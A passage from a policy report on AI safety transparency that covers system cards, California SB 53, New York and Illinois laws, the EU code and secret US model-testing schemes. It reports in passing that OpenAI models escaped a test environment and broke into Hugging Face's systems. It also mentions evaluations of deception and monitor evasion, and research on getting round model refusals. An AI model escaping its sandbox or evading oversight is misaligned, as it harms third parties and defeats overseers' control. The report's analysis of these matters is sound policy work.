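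The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published a card. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Google gave outsiders less information about its updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, released on 12 February 2026. The mode scored 84.6 per cent on a hard reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

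In September the Midas Project complained about OpenAI again. To comply with SB 53, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which committed it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did give readers a good deal of evidence, with sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitoring, and outside tests by UK AISI. But OpenAI did not publish its own rating of the model's loss-of-control risk on the framework's scale.

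By then state attorneys general had taken an interest for a different reason. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, announced a coalition of 15 states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena and joined colleagues from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

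Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office said that the scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta's claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026), and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and its Attorney General's office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal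 safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Both states allege that OpenAI misled the public, which is a broader charge than publishing a system card late.

### Did the protests change anything?

The best evidence that criticism changed a company's behaviour comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had said it would publish the model card when the model became generally available, which it announced on 17 June 2025. It published the card on 16 April, 62 days earlier and about two weeks after reporters began asking for it. But Google had also started selling access to developers in April, which may have given it another reason to publish early.

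OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 despite the criticism. In May 2025, a month later, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it promised to publish internal test results more often. The page covered harmful content, attempts to get round safeguards, false statements and conflicting instructions. It did not cover dangerous capability evaluations, so it had no figure comparable to Brindle's 71 per cent. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to its critics, but it may have planned the page before they spoke up.

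Practice looked better by 2026. xAI had published no safety report when it launched Grok 4, but its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. OpenAI had published no card for GPT-4.1, but eighteen months later its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra. However, SB 53 had come into force in between, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation give companies a reason to publish whether or not anyone complains. The British letter also did not prevent the Deep Think dispute six months later.

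Companies also wrote separate documents to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then, just before it took effect, published a compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI also has one document for the law and another for its own decisions. Keeping the two separate makes a breach harder to commit, and the law may not cover the stronger promises.

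Whether the protests influenced the laws is harder to establish. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, added its transparency requirements on 9 July 2025, the day xAI launched Grok 4, so the outcry over Grok cannot have prompted them. In his announcement, he credited the recommendations of an expert group convened by the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise traces the law's approach to that group's report, and describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. But the legislature also stated in the law that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Missing reports were therefore part of the argument for the law, even if no single episode caused it.

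The Hugging Face attack seems to have changed OpenAI's position more than the complaints about its reports had. Constantin (24 August 2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted a tougher version of SB 53, which it had earlier opposed.

Chinese developers offer a rough comparison, since they have faced much less of this pressure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The nine companies include Z.AI, which signed the commitments in Seoul, and MiniMax, which joined later. The review includes no comparable figure for American companies, and its count starts three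 years before the Seoul commitments, so it cannot show how much difference protest made.

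## What must AI developers publish today, and what may they leave out?

A large AI company that released a frontier model without a safety report would now probably break California law. No American state required such a report when OpenAI, Google and xAI released models without one in 2024 and 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. The state laws require large developers to publish a summary of their risk tests and the results. None expressly requires scores or methods, so a company may be able to comply by publishing little more than its conclusions.

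### The three state laws

California's law came first, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of these models need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

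Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, apply safeguards and use outside testers. They must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. This report, which can be a system card, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework.

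These definitions weaken two excuses that companies gave in 2025. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release, but under SB 53 a company deploys a model whenever it makes the model available for others to use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. That exception hardly covers an app open to anyone with a free account. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because better ones existed, but SB 53 defines frontier models only by computing power. Outsiders often can't check that figure because companies rarely disclose it.

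The law also limits which harms and which companies it covers. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside that definition. The law would also leave out many consumer products built on another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to New York's act, explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models have no duties under that act. SB 53 defines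 a developer in nearly the same way.

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The 2024 Seoul commitments let companies withhold commercial information only if the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. SB 53 has no such balancing test, so a company can redact a trade secret however much the public would gain from seeing it. The law also doesn't generally require developers to send the state the unredacted text.

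A developer may seldom need to redact anything, because the law requires summaries, and a summary can simply omit a score. The duty to explain redactions covers only text that a company removes from a document, so a transparency report with no redactions may still leave out most of what the company knows. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew of an alarming result and published a reassuring summary could breach this ban, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

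Some information goes only to the state. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper incident response. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised information on incidents, but SB 53 requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

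Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a first version of New York's law that required an annual independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither provision. It does create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider further publication requirements, so New York could one day require developers to publish scores without passing a new law.

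Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework rules. The company then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

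The developer sends the state the redacted copy too, and officials who ask for access get a version with redactions. Yet the act exempts "any unredacted version" of the report in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain the full report, perhaps in an investigation, but gave them no clear right to it.

The table compares these laws with the European rules.

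| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
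| What the public gets | Framework; summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, plus a redacted annual audit report | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| What only the authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full model report; serious incident reports |
| Grounds for removing material from public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information; protecting the safeguards |
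| Must readers learn of a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | Same | Same | No express rule for the public version |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers face them. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million for a breach in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

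### The European Union's rules

The EU gives officials more information than any American state does, but guarantees the public less. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. It also requires them to publish a summary of their training data, but not of their safety test results.

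Those results appear in the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model's risk assessment and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. It may redact this report only where national security law requires it. It must publish a shortened version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. A company can therefore give the AI Office a detailed report and argue that it needs to publish very little of it.

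Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply it to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive, including trade secrets, source code and information that bears on national security. This duty applies to the recipients, so the company can still publish the information.

### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 is modest, though Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It expressly does not require developers to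 hire one. Each designated organisation reports annually on its own standards, methods and funding, and may redact that report on the same grounds as SB 53 allows.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The registry must open by January 2029, after which nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, according to the legislature's digest of the bill on CalMatters' site. The two laws may make future audits more trustworthy, but they don't require developers to publish anything more.

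### One biology finding under each regime

Suppose that Brindle, the fictional chatbot company, has revenue of $2 billion and a model large enough to be covered by all these laws. After its 48-question quiz, it runs a trial in which 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that takes the same skills as growing a pathogen. Twenty have only the internet, and 4 succeed. The other 20 also have the helpful-only version of the model, and 13 succeed. Under Brindle's framework, this counts as substantial help to novices, and the model needs a filter before release. Brindle adds the filter and releases the model.

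In California, Brindle could probably comply with a statement like this: "We assessed the model for biological risk. It crossed our threshold for substantial help to novices, so we added safeguards. An outside firm took part in the testing." Readers would learn the conclusion, but not that 13 people succeeded instead of 4, or that the outside firm got past the filter in 3 of 50 attempts before Brindle repaired it. Brindle would not have to mention a redaction, because it would have left these results out when writing the statement rather than removing them afterward.

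Brindle might leave the result out altogether, arguing that help for novices falls short of the "expert-level assistance" in the law's definition. That argument would be weak if Brindle had run the trial as part of its framework, because the report must summarise every assessment of catastrophic risk under the framework, including the results.

The date of the trial matters more. If Brindle ran it a month after release, SB 53 does not expressly require the company to publish the result until it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The result also wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, because the model has not hurt anyone or tried to deceive Brindle. Brindle could stay silent, though it couldn't keep issuing reassuring statements about biological risk.

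From January 2027, New Yorkers would read the same three sentences, unless the state's new office had asked for more. In Illinois the statement would also have to be machine-readable, so software could compare it with other companies' reports. From 2028 the audit report would show whether Brindle had followed its own framework, such as by adding the filter before release. The auditor would check compliance but would not have to repeat the trial or publish its numbers.

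If Brindle had signed the EU's code, the AI Office would receive a detailed account of the trial and the safeguards. The public would get a high-level description, and Brindle could argue that even that was unnecessary because the filter had dealt with the risk. Europeans could still read the Californian statement on Brindle's website.

### How much companies disclose in practice

Companies can publish more than the law requires, as OpenAI did with its long system card for GPT-6 Astra. Ratings of the industry as a whole are poor, though they measure different things.

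*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, rates the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

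All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Such wording weakens the state laws, which penalise a company for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can check whether Brindle kept a promise to withhold any model that gives novices substantial help in a trial, but has almost nothing to check if Brindle promised only to "consider appropriate measures". Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. New York's requirement that frameworks describe the company's approach "in detail" may reduce this problem.

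The researchers scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. They also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some companies have rewritten their frameworks since, partly to comply with SB 53. The study criticised companies for weakening commitments without clear justification, and the law now requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

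The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators that include training data, computing power, risks and the effects of a product after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index changed its indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall doesn't show that companies became much more secretive. The index also gives credit for disclosing things that have little to do with danger, so IBM's high score is weak evidence that its models are safe.

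### Results before and after safeguards

Neither rating settles which results a developer should publish. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue for publishing two kinds. Tests run before safeguards are added show what a model could do if someone got round its protections or stole it, and tests run afterwards show how well the protections work. In Brindle's case, the quiz score of 71 per cent belongs to the first kind and the 3 successful attacks in 50 to the second. A reader needs the attack results to tell whether the public can reach the ability the quiz measured, and the quiz score to tell how much damage a successful attack could do.

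The researchers tried the idea on four models, all now outdated. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
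|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only by their knowledge. Although o1 complies about as rarely as Gemini 1.5 Pro, it knows far more, so a thief or a skilled attacker who got round its refusals would gain more from it. GPT-4o stands out as the most worrying of the four models only when knowledge and compliance are considered together. The researchers stress that their thresholds, 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, were arbitrary and that the exercise was a proof of concept. The chemistry questions are also only a rough guide to what a model could do in a laboratory.

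Bowen and colleagues compared companies' reports and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 from tests both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had reported only tests before safeguards for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google only tests after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta had offered one sentence on Llama 3.1, saying it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". All three state laws would let these differences continue, because they require summaries of a company's assessments without specifying which version of the model the company must test. Requiring results for both versions would be a small change to the text and would probably tell readers more than a longer report on only one.

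A company may need to repair its safeguards before it publishes the results of tests run before and after those safeguards were added. That hardly justifies permanently leaving out the earlier results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least disclose whether a model has crossed a threshold set in advance.

### Objections to wider duties

Developers object on commercial grounds that disclosure exposes secrets, including those of other firms. Martinez (2025) points out that companies often build and test models with third-party material covered by non-disclosure agreements, and that SB 53 allows redaction only in published documents. A company might therefore have to choose between breaking a contract and sending the state an incomplete report. This worry has some basis when an incident involves a partner's technology. However, SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement"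 of an incident and a summary of internal risks, neither of which needs much detail about how the model was built.

Business groups also argue that mandatory audits would come too early. At a hearing on AB 1405, summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She said that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The comparison partly supports Bennett's argument, because financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards and nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for dangerous capability evaluations. SB 813 is meant to produce criteria, but California's deadline for them is 1 January 2028, the day the audit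 duty begins in Illinois, so the first auditors there may have little to work from.

Companies would also prefer one national rule to a different one in each state. The three state laws differ little in what they require companies to publish, and all three let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. President Trump, who opposes state regulation of AI, signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. Pritzker complained when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald.

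SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency tested Brindle's model under a contract that barred publication of the results, Brindle could argue that the contract released it from its duty to tell Californians about them.

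## How much do governments reveal about the AI tests they run?

The US government keeps the terms of its AI testing secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a federal contract stops any company from publishing its test results. Its testing centre, now called CAISSI, stopped publishing assessments of named AI models in June 2026, and the White House has refused to release the rules of a new testing scheme. The British government publishes scores for some named models. The European Union's AI Office has almost no duty to tell the public what it learns.

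### What the executive order classifies

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells several agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

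The next paragraph of the order calls for "a voluntary framework with AI developers" and does not use the word "classified". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The government must protect the developer's confidential information, and the order rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

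There is a good case for classifying the benchmark, because publishing it would help attackers and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for hiding the framework is weaker, because it is a set of procedures, such as who may take part and how partners are chosen. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the biology quiz run by Brindle, the fictional chatbot company, would fall outside it.

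The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model." It also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials set the criteria too narrowly. Members of Congress would need to read the framework to judge how serious those gaps were.

### The framework stays private

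The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that it was complete but wouldn't describe it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said the White House had no plans to "broadcast" such material to everyone. The next day, officials went through the framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

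The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects from press reports. It reportedly covers closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. The framework apparently defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the company would have to restrict its own employees' access to the model and keep it in a secure environment that logs every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

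Open models are reportedly exempt. The exemption is debatable because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. There may be good reasons, such as the difficulty of holding back a model that volunteers develop in public, but the White House has not given them.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say in September that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and had found the process "productive". The public therefore knows that a review took place, which is level 1 of the five levels of disclosure, but not what the reviewers concluded.

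### Critics and defenders

People who disagree on most other AI policy questions objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, argued that it defeats the purpose of the tests, which is to have someone other than the developer tell the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. If nobody knows who the evaluators are or what criteria they use, a favourable review reassures no one, and people may suspect that a company's model passed because of its political connections or failed for political reasons. Cato accepted that some details could help attackers, but it favoured narrow restrictions on those details and saw no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

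On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they conceded that the government might legitimately withhold some portions, but insisted that it disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that a framework only the largest companies have read could help those companies influence the rules and leave smaller and open-source developers guessing. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left such developers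 out of its conversations.

Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, partly defended the secrecy. He agreed that it does not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. But he thought it wrong to conclude that the government was hiding something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He argued that private companies know far more than officials do about AI safety, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He saw the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private.

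This is a good reason not to assume that officials have a secret body of alarming results. It is a poor reason to withhold the framework, though, because publishing a thin document has few drawbacks and would stop people from imagining that it contains more. The government also later claimed that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, which is hard to believe of a document with almost nothing in it.

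A better defence is that the scheme is voluntary. Companies might refuse to hand over unreleased models if they feared that officials would publish the results or reveal their customers. That would justify keeping individual reviews confidential, but companies have much less reason to fear publication of the general rules. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks, since in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

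### Protect Democracy asks for the rules

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it sent matching requests to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) cover the framework's full text, the names of the companies involved, the legal authority for the scheme, and similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The group also requested faster handling than usual.

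FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request, and ten calendar days to decide whether to speed it up. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office asked for delivery by another route, while the Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer within the ten days. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to order the records released by the end of the month. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

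Two weeks later, it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's index of the withheld records.

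| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security reasons. ONCD claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the White House official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the document later. Longstanding rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under the personal supervision of a senior official. The framework may also quote the classified threshold.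 In that case ONCD could black out those lines and release the rest, because FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate. ONCD claimed that it could not separate anything in the 60 pages, but some of the framework presumably repeats what the executive order has already made public, such as the 30-day limit.

Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting what they share. That law might cover something a company sent to the government, but it is an odd basis for withholding a framework the government wrote itself.

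The government has a stronger argument under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted for national security purposes. OpenAI would have an obvious reason to keep rivals from seeing which hospitals or banks buy its most powerful models. But this argument justifies withholding only the names of customers, so it would not cover any criteria for choosing partners that the messages might contain.

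Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications, including legal advice, discussions before a decision and communications with the president. It fits the May order, which was a draft and reportedly included discussion with government lawyers. It fits the finished framework less well because American courts have generally held that the protection for discussions before a decision does not extend to rules an agency has adopted. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, but officials may have weakened their claim to it by showing the framework to companies.

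The draft order was the only record the government listed on its legal authority for either scheme, so the public can't read any official explanation of which laws allow the executive branch to run them. A voluntary scheme may need little legal authority, since officials are generally free to ask companies for help. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News in September that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

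No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December 2026. Under FOIA, a judge may read the withheld records in private before deciding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised on 4 November that within "the next week or two" a government task force would set out the laws that apply to AI companies, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. His promise covered laws and regulations, so it may not include a voluntary framework. Congress may press harder from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House.

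### CAISSI goes quiet

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also tests face recognition software. Until autumn 2026 it was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As CAISI, it published assessments that named the models it tested, including a September 2025 report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another DeepSeek assessment on 1 May 2026.

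Publishing flaws in a Chinese rival's models is politically easier than publishing flaws in the models of American companies, which give the centre early access voluntarily and could stop doing so. The Congressional Research Service noted that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. But in late 2024 the centre's predecessor and the British institute did publish joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

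The US government began to reveal less about its tests in May 2026. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the centre test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website six days later. A week after Trump signed the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. The reprint in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that officials had also ordered the removal of the May announcement. The centre continued to test models internally. Some people in the administration resented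 Cairncross's growing influence, so the halt may have been partly a contest over who controls testing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June to ask that the government publish the centre's research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that publication helps American researchers and developers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not claim that the public has a right to the findings. He also supported the NSA's role, so his letter suggests that a politician can want both classified testing and public reports.

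Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The original reason was that the government was implementing the order. The White House had said the framework was complete by 1 August, yet the centre was still not publishing in November. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry, though some people think a closer relationship with the president could bring it more money and influence. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

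The centre also has little money and no permanent director. AP put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's budget at almost six times the centre's and its staff at more than three times. A small centre would publish less than a large one even if officials let it publish everything, but a lack of money does not explain why it stopped publishing all at once.

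NIST had kept test results from the public before. In October 2024 it helped run an exercise, known as red-teaming, in which a few dozen researchers attacked AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by spreading misinformation or leaking personal data. The exercise also revealed shortcomings in a government standard meant to help companies test their systems. NIST finished its report near the end of President Biden's term but never published it. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had held back several AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The results were not classified, so ordinary political caution was apparently enough to keep them from the public.

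### Britain and the European Union

The table compares what officials and the public can learn, using the five levels: that a test took place (1), the verdict (2), the scores (3), the method (4) and the hazardous detail (5).

| Body | What officials may see | What the public learns from the government |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, until June 2026 | Levels 1 to 4, sometimes 5 | Up to level 3 for some named models |
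| CAISSI and the secret framework, since June 2026 | Levels 1 to 5 | Nothing about individual tests; a company may disclose level 1 itself |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Levels 1 to 4, sometimes 5 | Level 3 and parts of level 4 for some named models; other scores without names |
| EU AI Office | Levels 1 to 4 for companies that signed the code of practice | No guarantee of even level 1 |

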